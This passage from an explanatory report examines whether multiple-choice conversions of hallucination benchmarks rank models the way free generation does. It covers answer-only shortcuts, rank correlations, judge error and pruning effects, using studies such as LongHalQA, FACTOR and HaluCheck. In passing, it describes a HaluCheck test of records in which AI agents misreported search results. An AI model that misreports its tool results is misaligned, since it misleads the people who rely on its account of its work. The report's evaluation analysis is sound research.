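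The trained classifier's scores need similar caution, because the classifier learned from many labelled items of the same test, which a model taking the test normally hasn't done. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before this training and 41% after it. Chandak and colleagues describe the trained score as a lower limit on how well the options can be told apart, because a better classifier might find more patterns. The score isn't a lower limit on how much a tested model relies on those patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that models don't always use available shortcuts.

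The most relevant check for a test already in use is to give the tested models only the options, in the same format and with the same number of worked examples as in the main test. A trained classifier is more useful while someone is still building a test, since it can find patterns that later models might learn to use.

### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest measure is to leave the items unchanged and publish the options-only score next to the normal one, as Balepur and colleagues recommend. This requires one extra run per model. Readers shouldn't subtract one score from the other, however, because a model that can answer an item without the image may still have used the image when it was provided.

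Another approach is to remove items that a model gets right without seeing the question or image. This also removes sound items, because a model that guesses gets about a quarter of four-option items right. For *LongHalQA*'s continuation questions, guessing alone could remove about 535 items. Repeating the run with the options in different orders, and removing only items that the model gets right every time, would reduce this loss.

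Filtering can also create a new shortcut. If the right option is the longest in 60% of a four-option test's items and a builder deletes all of those items, the longest option is never right in the ones that remain. A model that learns to avoid it can then guess from three options instead of four. Something similar may have happened with GoldenSwag. Models prompted without the question did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

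A builder can prevent the majority vote by writing each distractor independently instead of editing the true sentence. But if a person wrote the true sentence and a model wrote the others, style may reveal the answer, as it probably does in HellaSwag. Balepur and colleagues advise producing all the options in the same way. For a continuation question, several models could continue the same prefix, and people could sort the continuations into true and false. This checking would be expensive, and the builder would lose the control that FACTOR gives over which facts the test covers.

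Balanced edits keep more of that control. The builder changes two parts of the true sentence and uses every combination of the original and changed parts. For Donne, the options would be Chief Justice in 1985, Chief Justice in 1987, Queen's Representative in 1985 and Queen's Representative in 1987. Each office and each year appears twice, so a vote can't single out the true option. But the last option is easier to reject because it contains two errors. The item also tests only two details, while an ordinary FACTOR item can test three. Balancing also doesn't remove cues within a single option, such as one office being much more familiar than the other.

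Pairing items, as Balepur and Rudinger did, removes the benefit of both kinds of cue. For a test based on documents, a builder could write two versions of the TechCorp report, one where the company misses expectations and one where it beats them, and offer the same two summaries with each. A model that ignored the report and always preferred the same summary would get exactly half the items right. However, the builder has to invent one of the reports, and a test based on photographs would need a second photograph for which the distractor is true. Tests of facts about the world are harder still to pair, because the builder has to find two questions that fit the same two answers. Balepur and Rudinger kept only 11% of their original questions, and having two options per item raised chance accuracy to 50%.

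## Whether converted scores rank models as free generation does

Even without shortcuts, a converted test can replace a free-form test only if the two agree, so researchers give the same models both tests and compare the results. The tests only need to rank the models in the same order if the goal is to choose the one that hallucinates least, but estimating how often it hallucinates requires closer agreement.

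### Nine models on LongHalQA

Qiu and colleagues made this comparison for all the models in *LongHalQA* but GPT-4o, nine of the ten. They randomly picked 200 image descriptions and 200 conversations from the continuation questions and showed the models the image and the prefix, without the four options. Each model wrote a continuation, and GPT-4 graded it. In the table, "choosing" is the score on the continuation questions and "writing" is the score GPT-4 gave.

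| Model | Choosing | Rank | Writing | Rank | Writing minus choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 61.50% | 1 | 65.75% | 1 | +4.25 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 56.03% | 2 | 63.00% | 2 | +6.97 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.36% | 3 | 55.25% | 4 | +4.89 |
| MiniCPM-V2-2B | 46.25% | 4 | 54.00% | 5 | +7.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 43.40% | 5 | 59.50% | 3 | +16.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 37.58% | 6 | 53.50% | 6 | +15.92 |
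| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.57% | 7 | 50.50% | 8 | +13.93 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.08% | 8 | 52.50% | 7 | +16.42 |
| Fuyu-8B | 23.67% | 9 | 11.50% | 9 | -12.17 |

The two rankings are clearly similar. Spearman's rank correlation expresses how similar in one number. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

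LLaVA-1.6-7B moves by two places and four other models move by one, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/720$, or about 0.93. Of the 36 pairs of models, 33 are in the same order in both rankings. Qiu and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent and conclude that the continuation questions capture how models generate text.

But nine models are a small sample, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 0.99 for the correlation. This interval is too optimistic because it treats the ranks as exact. With 400 texts, a writing score near 54% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so two models need to be roughly 7 points apart before the difference is unlikely to be luck. The margin may be somewhat smaller in practice because all the models continued the same texts. Five of the nine have writing scores between 50.50% and 55.25%,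 and their order could easily have been different. The correlation is about 0.80 if these five count as tied, and 0.53 if their true order is the reverse of the measured one.

The three models at the extremes also contribute a lot to the correlation. Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-1.6-34B are far larger than the others, and Fuyu-8B is so far behind in both tasks that almost any test would put it last. Among the remaining six, the correlation is 0.77. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree or disagree at least that strongly about one time in ten. The comparison gives good evidence that the continuation questions can separate strong models from weak ones, but little about models in the middle, where someone choosing between two similar models would most want help. To detect a 5-point difference between two models' writing scores four times out of five, a tester would need about 1,550 texts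 per model, nearly four times as many as Qiu and colleagues used.

The multiple-choice scores use all 2,139 continuation questions, but the models continued only 400 of these freely, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. Scoring the choices on the same 400 would have removed any such difference. Both scores do, however, give descriptions and conversations equal weight.

The models also continued GPT-4V's supposedly error-free prefixes instead of writing whole descriptions. In ordinary use, a model continues its own text, including any errors it has already made. A model that makes few mistakes at first but builds on them could do better here than when describing a photograph from the beginning.

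### Is it only size?

If larger models simply score higher on both tests, the rankings will agree whatever else the tests measure. Two models with 2 billion parameters beat LLaVA-1.5-13B on both tests, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. But on the free-form test they led by only 1.75 and 0.5 points, well within the error.

Comparing models of similar size gives better evidence. LLaVA-1.6-7B beat LLaVA-1.5-7B by 7.3 points in choosing and 7.0 in writing, and the difference in writing is just large enough that it is unlikely to be luck. Fuyu-8B, though slightly larger, was far behind both in both tasks. The continuation questions therefore seem to measure something besides model size. It could still be general ability rather than a specific tendency to hallucinate, because a newer model with better training usually improves at many things.

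### Why the writing scores are closer together

Eight of the nine models scored higher on free generation than on multiple choice, as would be expected if they left out low-confidence details when writing. The weaker models gained most. Without Fuyu-8B, the multiple-choice scores span 25 points and the free-generation scores only 15.

Errors by the judge could also have narrowed the range. Suppose GPT-4 accepts a share $a$ of the continuations that are free of hallucination and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of those that aren't. If a model writes a share $p$ of its continuations without hallucination, its score will be

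$$ap + b(1 - p) = b + (a - b)p$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, a real difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 6. The models stay in the same order as long as $a$ and $b$ are the same for all of them. If GPT-4 grades one model's style more leniently than another's, the order can change.

Qiu and colleagues built *LongHalQA* partly to avoid judge models, yet its main evidence of validity comes from one, which is a little awkward. In 2024 they had few alternatives besides paying people to check 3,600 continuations. But the result measures agreement with GPT-4's assessments of the continuations, and agreement with the photographs themselves could be higher or lower. A human check of even a few hundred continuations would give estimates of $a$ and $b$ and show whether they differ between models.

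### FACTOR and what two models wrote

FACTOR, the test built from edited true sentences, has a small human check of this kind. Muhlgay and colleagues first ran the test on 17 open models from three families: GPT-2 (110 million to 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion) and OPT (125 million to 66 billion). Within each family, larger models generally did better. The highest scores were 58.0% on the Wikipedia items, 68.1% on the news items and 55.9% on the specialist questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

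Across families, size predicted scores less reliably. GPT-NeoX-20B had the top score on Wikipedia, but its lead over the much larger OPT-66B (57.7%) was within sampling error. The GPT-Neo family did best on Wikipedia and the OPT family on news, probably because of their training data. So two tests made by the same method can rank models differently if they cover different subjects.

Muhlgay and colleagues selected two models, GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B, to compare choosing a completion with writing freely. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The two models had nearly the same perplexity on Wikipedia text (7.4 and 7.6), but OPT-66B had a higher FACTOR score. If FACTOR measured only how well a model predicts text, the two models should have been about equally truthful when writing.

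Each item in this check tested the smallest fact that differed between the true sentence and one of its false versions. In the item about Donne, one false version changes "he became Chief Justice" to "he declined the position of Chief Justice", so the fact tested is that he became Chief Justice. The model received the prefix and the start of the sentence, up to where the two versions diverge ("After completing his term, he"), and wrote the rest. Annotators marked whether the result was true, false or neutral about that fact. For instance, a completion saying that Donne retired to his farm might be neutral.

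Each model wrote three completions per item for 100 items where it had given the true sentence a higher probability than the false one, and for 100 where it had not. Of the 1,200 completions, 14.5% were discarded because they were badly formed or because the "false" version didn't contradict the true one. The two groups were then weighted to reflect how often each model gives the true sentence the higher probability across the Wikipedia items.

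| | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| FACTOR score on Wikipedia items | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| Completions that were true about the fact | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Completions that were false about the fact | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Neutral completions | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| True share, leaving out neutral completions | 24.8% | 38.8% |

OPT-66B did better on both tests, as Muhlgay and colleagues had hoped. Its lead grew from 4 points in multiple choice to 14 points in free generation, whereas the gap between models in *LongHalQA* narrowed.

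But the 14 points depend on leaving out the neutral completions, which were more than half of the total. The two models wrote something false about the fact almost equally often, in 30.5% and 28.4% of completions. The main difference was that OPT-66B stated the true fact more often. The models are therefore nearly equal in hallucinations per completion, but OPT-66B is right more often when it addresses the fact. FACTOR seems to match the second measure better, which makes sense because it tests whether a model favours a particular true fact over false versions of it.

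The sample is also small. Excluding the discarded and neutral completions leaves roughly 230 for each model, and these come in groups of three from the same items, so they carry less information than 230 independent completions would. More importantly, the comparison covers only one pair of models. A test unrelated to writing would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly, and OPT-66B is eleven times as large as the other model, so size alone could explain the result.

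The results within each model are somewhat more convincing. When OPT-66B gave the true sentence the higher probability, 46.6% of its non-neutral completions were true, compared with 4.6% when it gave the false one the higher probability. For GPT-J-6B, the figures were 30.0% and 10.5%. Model size can't explain these differences, because each comparison involves a single model. They suggest that FACTOR's probabilities are related to what a model writes, which is a reason to expect FACTOR to rank models as free generation does. Confirming this would require repeating the check with perhaps ten or fifteen models, including several of about the same size.

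### When a gap between formats changes the order

The writing scores in these studies are sometimes higher than the choosing scores and sometimes lower. This doesn't matter for the ranking if the gap is the same for every model. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the choosing scores of two models, with $c_1$ the higher, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the number of points each loses when it has to write. The difference between their writing scores is then

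$$(c_1 - c_2) - (g_1 - g_2)$$

If the weaker model loses more, $g_1 - g_2$ is negative, so the difference between the models grows and their order stays the same. If the stronger model loses more, the difference shrinks, and the order changes only when the extra loss is greater than the original difference.

*LongHalQA* reports two models whose ranking reversed between formats. Qwen2-VL-2B led LLaVA-1.6-7B by 7.0 points on multiple choice but trailed it by 4.3 points on free generation. The multiple-choice lead is too large to be due to chance, but the free-generation lead might be.

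The gap between a model's converted and free-generation scores can change the order of models with close scores if it depends on something other than how good they are, such as their training or how readily they commit to details. A gap that shrinks steadily as models get stronger does not change their order.

### News questions, where the order held

More recently, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on facts from BBC reports published the same day, such as which city was hosting a round of peace talks. The main test ran for two weeks in February 2026 and had 2,100 questions with five options each. They then ran one day's questions, from 6 April, both with and without options to find out how much the options helped.

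Three language models graded the written answers by answer matching. All three agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so the choice of grader made little difference. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on the grader.

Every chatbot did worse without answer options, and the weaker ones generally lost more. GPT-4o-mini lost 22 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, although Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 questions in four languages while the others answered 150 in six. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever model did the grading. Two random orders of six would match once in 720 tries on average.

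Subtracting the losses from the February scores shows how this affects the gap between models, though only as an illustration, because the losses come from a different day.

| | With options | Loss | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 13 | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 22 | 47% |
| Difference | 26 | | 35 |

The accuracy gap between GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4 grows from 26 to 35 points when the options are removed, but the ratio of their error rates falls. With options, GPT-4o-mini makes about six times as many errors as Grok 4 (31% against 5%). Without them, it makes about three times as many (53% against 18%). The multiple-choice results therefore understate the difference in accuracy but overstate how many times more reliable Grok 4 is. They also greatly understate Grok 4's error rate for written answers.

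The rankings match partly because these chatbots are so different. GPT-4o-mini is an older, smaller model that was 16 points behind the next one in February. The top three were within 2 points of each other, and with 150 questions they could easily have swapped places by chance. Agreement between the formats also can't reveal a bias that both share. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the questions and came first in the main test, and any advantage it had from writing the questions would remain after the options were removed.

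These tests also measure news retrieval as much as hallucination. Suzgun and colleagues attributed about 72% of the errors in the main test to chatbots finding no useful source or finding a different one with other details. An answer based on the wrong article is false, but the chatbot may have reported that article faithfully. When the researchers put subtle false premises into questions in another part of the study, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Models with similar scores on well-formed questions can therefore differ greatly when a user gets a detail wrong.

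### Exam questions, where it didn't

Chandak and colleagues found a less reassuring result for 17 models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the second of which is a small set of very hard science questions. They kept only questions that two human annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered the same questions in both formats, and a language model matched the written answers to the reference. Using identical questions and giving the grader the right answer avoids two weaknesses of the *LongHalQA* comparison.

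Several models changed rank when they had to write their answers. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped the most. Some smaller commercial models rose, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rankings by written answer hardly changed when Chandak and colleagues used a different model for matching, so the choice of grader probably doesn't explain these changes in rank.

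They suggest that companies train their commercial models mainly for chat, where users want written answers, while developers of some open models judge their progress by multiple-choice tests. If that is right, the loss from removing the options depends on how a model was trained as well as how good it is, so removing them can change the ranking. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits which models rose and which fell.

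Some changes in rank are not meaningful. On GPQA-Diamond, a score near 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so neighbouring models would often swap places even if they took the same test twice. Chandak and colleagues marked only some of the changes as statistically significant.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to hallucination tests. A wrong answer to a physics question may come from a calculation error, which few people would call a hallucination as they would an invented bench in a photo description. Removing the options also lowered scores here, by more than 20 points across models on GPQA-Diamond, whereas most of the models that Qiu and colleagues compared scored higher without options. A converted test made from questions with short factual answers probably behaves more like these exams than like *LongHalQA*.

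The chatbot study and the exam study don't necessarily conflict. The six chatbots are all commercial products built for conversation, so their scores should differ mainly because of ability. The 17 models in the exam study are more varied. A ranking from a converted test is therefore most likely to hold when the models have had similar training and differ clearly in strength. It is least reliable for comparing models that have similar scores and come from developers with different priorities, which is a common reason to look at a leaderboard.

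### Size within one family

Comparing different sizes of one model removes most differences in training. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025), in *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA*, did this with three versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They took 100 questions each from HaluEval and *TruthfulQA* and presented them as open questions, as multiple-choice questions with three options, and as lists from which the model had to pick the odd one out. Averaged over everything, the hallucination rate fell with size:

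- 79.0% for the model with 2 billion parameters
- 73.6% for the one with 9 billion
- 63.9% for the one with 27 billion

The paper is inconsistent about whether the rate fell equally in each format. Its introduction and conclusion describe open questions as the format with the most hallucinations, but its results section reports more with multiple choice. The paper gives detailed rates only for the open questions, grouped by features such as names, numbers and negation.

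However, the plain average of all the published rates for open questions is about 88% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest, a drop of less than 4 points, while the overall average dropped by 15. If both are ordinary averages, most of the improvement with size must have come from the two formats in which the model picks an answer. A converted test would then overstate how much writing improves with model size. This is a rough calculation from a paper with an unresolved contradiction, so it does little more than justify a proper comparison.

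The open questions from *TruthfulQA* also didn't show a steady improvement. The model with 9 billion parameters hallucinated more than the one with 2 billion in all five groups of questions. In the group with names, for example, the rate rose from 89% to 94% and then fell to 88% for the largest model. On HaluEval, the rate for the same group fell from 84% to 77% to 76%. The difference may come from the subject matter, because a model that has learned more from its training text may also have learned more of the popular misconceptions that *TruthfulQA* asks about. Differences of a few points on 100 questions could also be chance. Either way, whether a converted score rises with model size is not a good test of its validity, since it can rise without reflecting how much models hallucinate when they write freely, and a valid score may not rise at all if the questions are about common myths.

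### Finding errors and avoiding them

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models detect errors with how often they hallucinate in their own writing. The team is different from the one behind *LongHalQA*. Their test, HaluCheck, includes encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions in English and Chinese, some with planted errors. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to say whether each text contained a hallucination, point to the wrong words and correct them. Models that hallucinated less in their own writing also tended to locate the wrong words more accurately. The team suggests this is because both tasks draw on the same factual knowledge.

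This gives converted tests some support, because choosing a continuation also involves recognising errors. But the models had to find errors in a finished text, without alternatives to compare. The 14 models also range from 8 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems. Almost any two tests of knowledge will correlate in such a varied group, so the result is only weak evidence that, among models of similar ability, those better at detecting errors also make fewer when they write.

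Within one family, detection mostly improved with size, at least for facts. On the Chinese texts, four Qwen3 models scored as follows, with half a point for answering "uncertain":

| Parameters | Detecting factual errors | Detecting errors in agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 52.80% | 54.90% |
| 14 billion | 57.47% | 50.55% |
| 32 billion | 60.22% | 47.50% |
| 235 billion | 63.12% | 50.50% |

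The last column is about records of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools, where a model had to notice that the agent had, for example, misreported a search result. The smallest model did best, but none of the four did well, given that guessing gets 50%, so the order probably means little. Scores on the English records were higher and rose slightly with model size, from 66.55% to 70.25%. A test that is too hard for all the models can't be used to rank them, even if it closely matches the task of interest.

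The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. In one part of HaluCheck, models label 500 English descriptions of invented people, places and events as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. "Hallucinated" earns a full point and "uncertain" earns half a point. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 95.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53.4%, but Qwen3-8B accepted some of the invented descriptions as true and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time, which earned it 46.6 points. The other 6.8 points must come from descriptions it called hallucinated, and the two shares of answers add up to 100%. Qwen3-8B answered "uncertain" 2.2% of the time, and the same calculation shows that it accepted 3.0% of the descriptions.

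The HaluCheck team see the cautious answers as a sign that stronger models can recognise gaps in their knowledge, and suggest that the high scores of some smaller models may reflect overconfidence. Every description in this part is invented, so a model that called everything hallucinated would score 100%. A cautious model is likely to do well in a free-form test that penalises only false statements, because it can decline to answer. It loses that advantage in a converted test without an "I don't know" option, so the two tests can rank models differently.

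## Why a model can pick the right answer and still write a wrong one

The multiple-choice and free-form versions of a test can rank models in the same order and still give different results on a large share of the questions. Researchers measure how often the results differ by asking a model each question in both formats.

### Agreement on single questions

MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, suits this comparison because a program can check whether a written answer equals the reference. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write answers to its hardest problems, then graded the model on the same problems in several other ways.

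They measured how closely each method agreed with the true result on each problem. Raw agreement can overstate how good a grader is, as it can for judges when hallucinations are rare, so they used Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement by chance. Let $P_o$ be the share of problems on which the method and the truth agree, and let $m$ be the average of two shares, the share that the method marks right and the share that is right. Then

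$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1 - m)^2$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Separate verification of each option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
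| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

Separate verification put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with a pi of 0.43 and both estimates near one half, verification must have given the wrong verdict on about 28% of the problems. The totals were close only because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

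With ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer in 85% of the disagreements between the two formats. If about 52% of the written answers were right, the multiple-choice score would be roughly 76%, and the model would have picked the right option for about 60% of the problems it got wrong in writing. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

Likelihood scores were almost unrelated (0.07) to whether the model could solve the problem. One likely reason is that the model had to assign a probability to the final answer without writing out its working, and working matters a great deal in mathematics. Continuation questions need less working, and FACTOR's likelihood scores did help predict what two models wrote on the same items. The relationship is therefore probably stronger in hallucination tests than 0.07.

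Chandak and colleagues needed human graders for answers in words. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 800 answers to MMLU-Pro questions and about 800 to GPQA-Diamond questions. Two of the researchers graded them, using web searches and calculators. On questions with a single clear answer, the two graders agreed with each other most closely, and recent models doing answer matching, including small ones such as Qwen3-4B, agreed with them almost as closely. Judge models without a reference answer agreed less with the human grades, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were accepting wrong answers. Multiple choice and separate verification agreed least with the human grades.

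This comparison somewhat favours answer matching. The graders couldn't solve such specialised questions themselves, so they compared each answer with the reference, as answer matching does. But this advantage doesn't explain why multiple choice did worse than the judges, which had no reference either.

### Damaging a model's writing but not its choosing

Pruning removes some of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make it cheaper to run. Researchers can also use it to test which abilities survive when a model is damaged. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and compared its answers before and after. They asked 200 short questions in each of nine languages, always with a passage containing the information the model needed.

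The comparison used only questions that the original model had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and free-form formats. After pruning, the model still chose the right option but could no longer write the right answer for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The original model had written all of these answers correctly, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain the failures.

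The pruned model often came close to writing the right answer. On questions where it could choose that answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among all the tokens the model could have written next. On questions that the original model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17. Wen and colleagues had the model always write its most probable token, so it never wrote an answer whose first token ranked third. When they randomly sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 57.0% of the questions before pruning and 56.3% after. Accuracy with the most probable tokens fell much further, from 46.9% to 37.8%.

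The choice of wrong options probably enlarges the gap between formats. They were answers to other questions in the same language, so the right option may often have been the only one that appeared in the passage. When Wen and colleagues tried wrong options with more similar spelling, the overall share of questions the model answered correctly in multiple-choice form but not in free-form hardly changed (26.5%, compared with 27.2%). But a similarly spelled option can still be absent from the passage.

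The other feature is the grading, which required the written answer to contain the reference answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer counted as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century. The pruned model had become vaguer but hadn't hallucinated. Adding one worked example to the prompt also cut the accuracy lost to pruning in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, so some of the failures may have come from answer style.

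Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, pruning reduced the smaller models' ability to choose the right answer at least as much as their ability to write it. Only the 8 and 14 billion parameter models clearly kept their ability to choose while their writing got worse. A multiple-choice test would therefore detect the damage in a small Qwen3 model but could miss it in a larger one. This may not hold for other model families. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, could still choose but no longer write the right answer to 49.6% of the questions it had previously got right in both formats.

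### Timestamps and gods

Undamaged models show a similar gap. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings lasting from ten minutes to more than two hours. They asked 1,080 questions both with four answer options and with none. Several judge models marked the written answers against a list of points that a good answer should include.

For five commercial models from the Gemini and Qwen families, written answers scored 53.8% on average when the model had picked the right option and 34.1% when it hadn't. Huang and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the choice predicts the quality of the written answer. The AUC is the probability that a written answer gets a higher mark when the model picked the right option than one where it picked a wrong option, with ties counting as half. It was 0.65, and 0.5 would mean the choice predicts nothing.

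The low value partly reflects the marking, because the written answers also earned credit for supporting details that the multiple-choice questions didn't test. Counting only clear passes and failures, which leaves out about 39% of the written answers, avoids some of this problem. In 19% of all cases, a model chose the right option but clearly failed in writing, and in 6% it did the reverse. The models chose correctly 68.6% of the time. If they guessed at random among the options whenever they didn't know, lucky guesses would make up about 10% of all cases, too few to explain the whole 19%. The options also contained clues to the answer, since GPT-5.4 chose correctly 40.9% of the time without hearing the recording.

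The clearest failures were about time. One question asked when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten minutes. All five models picked the correct time, 08:12, from four options. When asked to write the time, they gave 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44, though two of them quoted the testimonial's opening sentence correctly. The opposite happened in another case, where all five models wrote a correct summary of a recording, but four picked a more dramatic, wrong summary from the options.

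The gap is even larger for facts about mythology. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, asked 18 open models to name figures such as the supreme sky god or the sun god in ten mythologies. The multiple-choice version listed the figures who fill the same role in each of the ten mythologies. The models averaged 67% when choosing and 26% when writing, and every model did better at choosing. Phi-4 scored 86% when choosing and 31% when writing. Guessing explains little of this gap, because guessing among ten options would score only 10%.

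However, the two versions test different knowledge. Choosing Thor as the Norse sky god from that list only requires knowing that Thor is Norse, since every other option comes from another culture. Writing the name requires knowing which Norse god has the role. The answer key also gives Thor for this role, following an index of folklore, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief Norse sky god is Odin. A model that wrote "Odin", which is not on the list, would therefore fail to match the key.

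Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models hold the cultural knowledge internally but lose it when they write. Part of their evidence is a simple classifier that identified the right culture from a model's internal activity with 79% accuracy on average. But the model's input already contained the god's name. A model can recognise that a given name is Norse without being able to recall it, so neither the classifier nor the multiple-choice test measures the recall that writing requires.

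### What the options supply

A model that sees the right answer among the options may not need to recall it. Wen and colleagues tested this by having the model write its answer after seeing different lists of candidates. Accuracy was 46.9% without a list and 75.8% with a list that included the right answer. It fell to 42.2% with only the three wrong candidates and to 32.1% with four unrelated ones. The improvement therefore came from seeing the right answer itself, and seeing what kind of answer the question called for didn't help.

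Options also help a model notice its mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models often begin a multiple-choice question by solving it as if there were no options. If their result isn't on the list, they try again or check the options one by one. A model writing freely has no list to check against, so its first result becomes the answer. For example, a model that counts five plates in a photograph of four could catch the error if the only options were three and four, but it would have no such check when writing a description.

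In other ways, writing an answer is easier than choosing one, because the model can stay vague, as the pruned model did with "the 15th century", or say that it doesn't know. Models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They blame the way developers test models, since nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong, which rewards guessing.

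The size and direction of the gap between the formats therefore depend on the question. A model can be much vaguer in a description than in an exam answer, which probably helps explain why most models did better at writing than at multiple choice in *LongHalQA* but worse in the exam study.

### Other people's mistakes and other people's text

A multiple-choice version of a free-form test shows whether a model avoids the wrong answers listed as options, but the model may be prone to different errors. In the mythology study, when a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five wrong answers all began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. Three or even nine distractors can't cover errors that vary this much.

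Conversely, a model may fail on errors that it would never make in its own text. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) demonstrated this with English-to-German translation in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, such as a true sentence and an edited false one in FACTOR, and likelihood scoring shows which one the model scores as more likely.

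Researchers deliberately tested for mistakes that translation models hardly ever make. They paired human translations into German with versions containing such a mistake. One test replaced a noun with "Ding", the German for "thing", so that the Prague stock market fell "towards thing" instead of by the end of trading. Small models trained to imitate a larger one scored the wrong version higher in 5.3% of the pairs. For another implausible mistake, using the genitive case after prepositions that take the dative, the figure was 8.8%. The models almost never make these mistakes when they translate, so the test results would be misleading on their own.

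When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations, these figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. They attribute the difference to how unlike the model's own writing the test sentences were. A model's preference between two sentences it would never write is a poor predictor of what it does write. In the "Ding" test, the average log-probability per token was 2.5 lower for the human-based sentences than for the small models' own translations. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token was about 12 times less probable ($e^{2.5} \approx 12$). With machine-made sentences, the difference was 0.7, or a factor of 2.

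The machine-made sentences may also have been easier. Vamvas and Sennrich dropped many machine translations that they couldn't check automatically against the human version, and they acknowledge that this probably removed some difficult cases. They consider this acceptable for predicting a model's ordinary output, but recommend human-written pairs for testing how a model handles unusual text.

The same problem affects FACTOR more than *LongHalQA*, because FACTOR compares the probabilities of sentences based on human writing, while GPT-4V's sentences may be closer to what another vision-language model would write. But the tested model still doesn't write the options or the prefix in *LongHalQA*. It continues from the details in GPT-4V's text, in GPT-4V's order. If it would have described the table without mentioning the plates, its answer to the question about plates doesn't correspond to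 anything it would have written.

A supplied prefix also hides how one error can lead to more. Suppose two models each make an error in 5% of sentences after a correct prefix. Once it has made an error, the first model's rate stays at 5%, but the second's rises to 20% because it keeps later sentences consistent with what it has already written. The two models would score the same on continuation questions that reflected their 5% rate, but in a ten-sentence text the first would make 0.5 errors on average and the second about 0.8.

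Even without this effect, longer texts are more likely to contain an error. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of ten-sentence texts contain at least one error ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). A model can therefore score well on single sentences even though its full descriptions often contain errors.

### Is choosing like picking among drafts?

Qiu and colleagues claim that the continuation questions in *LongHalQA* simulate a model selecting among its own outputs. Ordinary generation has no such step, but some systems draft several answers and pick one, and the questions might fairly imitate those systems.

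Suppose a model drafts four continuations, and each has an independent probability $p$ of being free of hallucination. A *LongHalQA* item has exactly one such continuation, and the probability that four drafts match this pattern is

$$4p(1-p)^3$$

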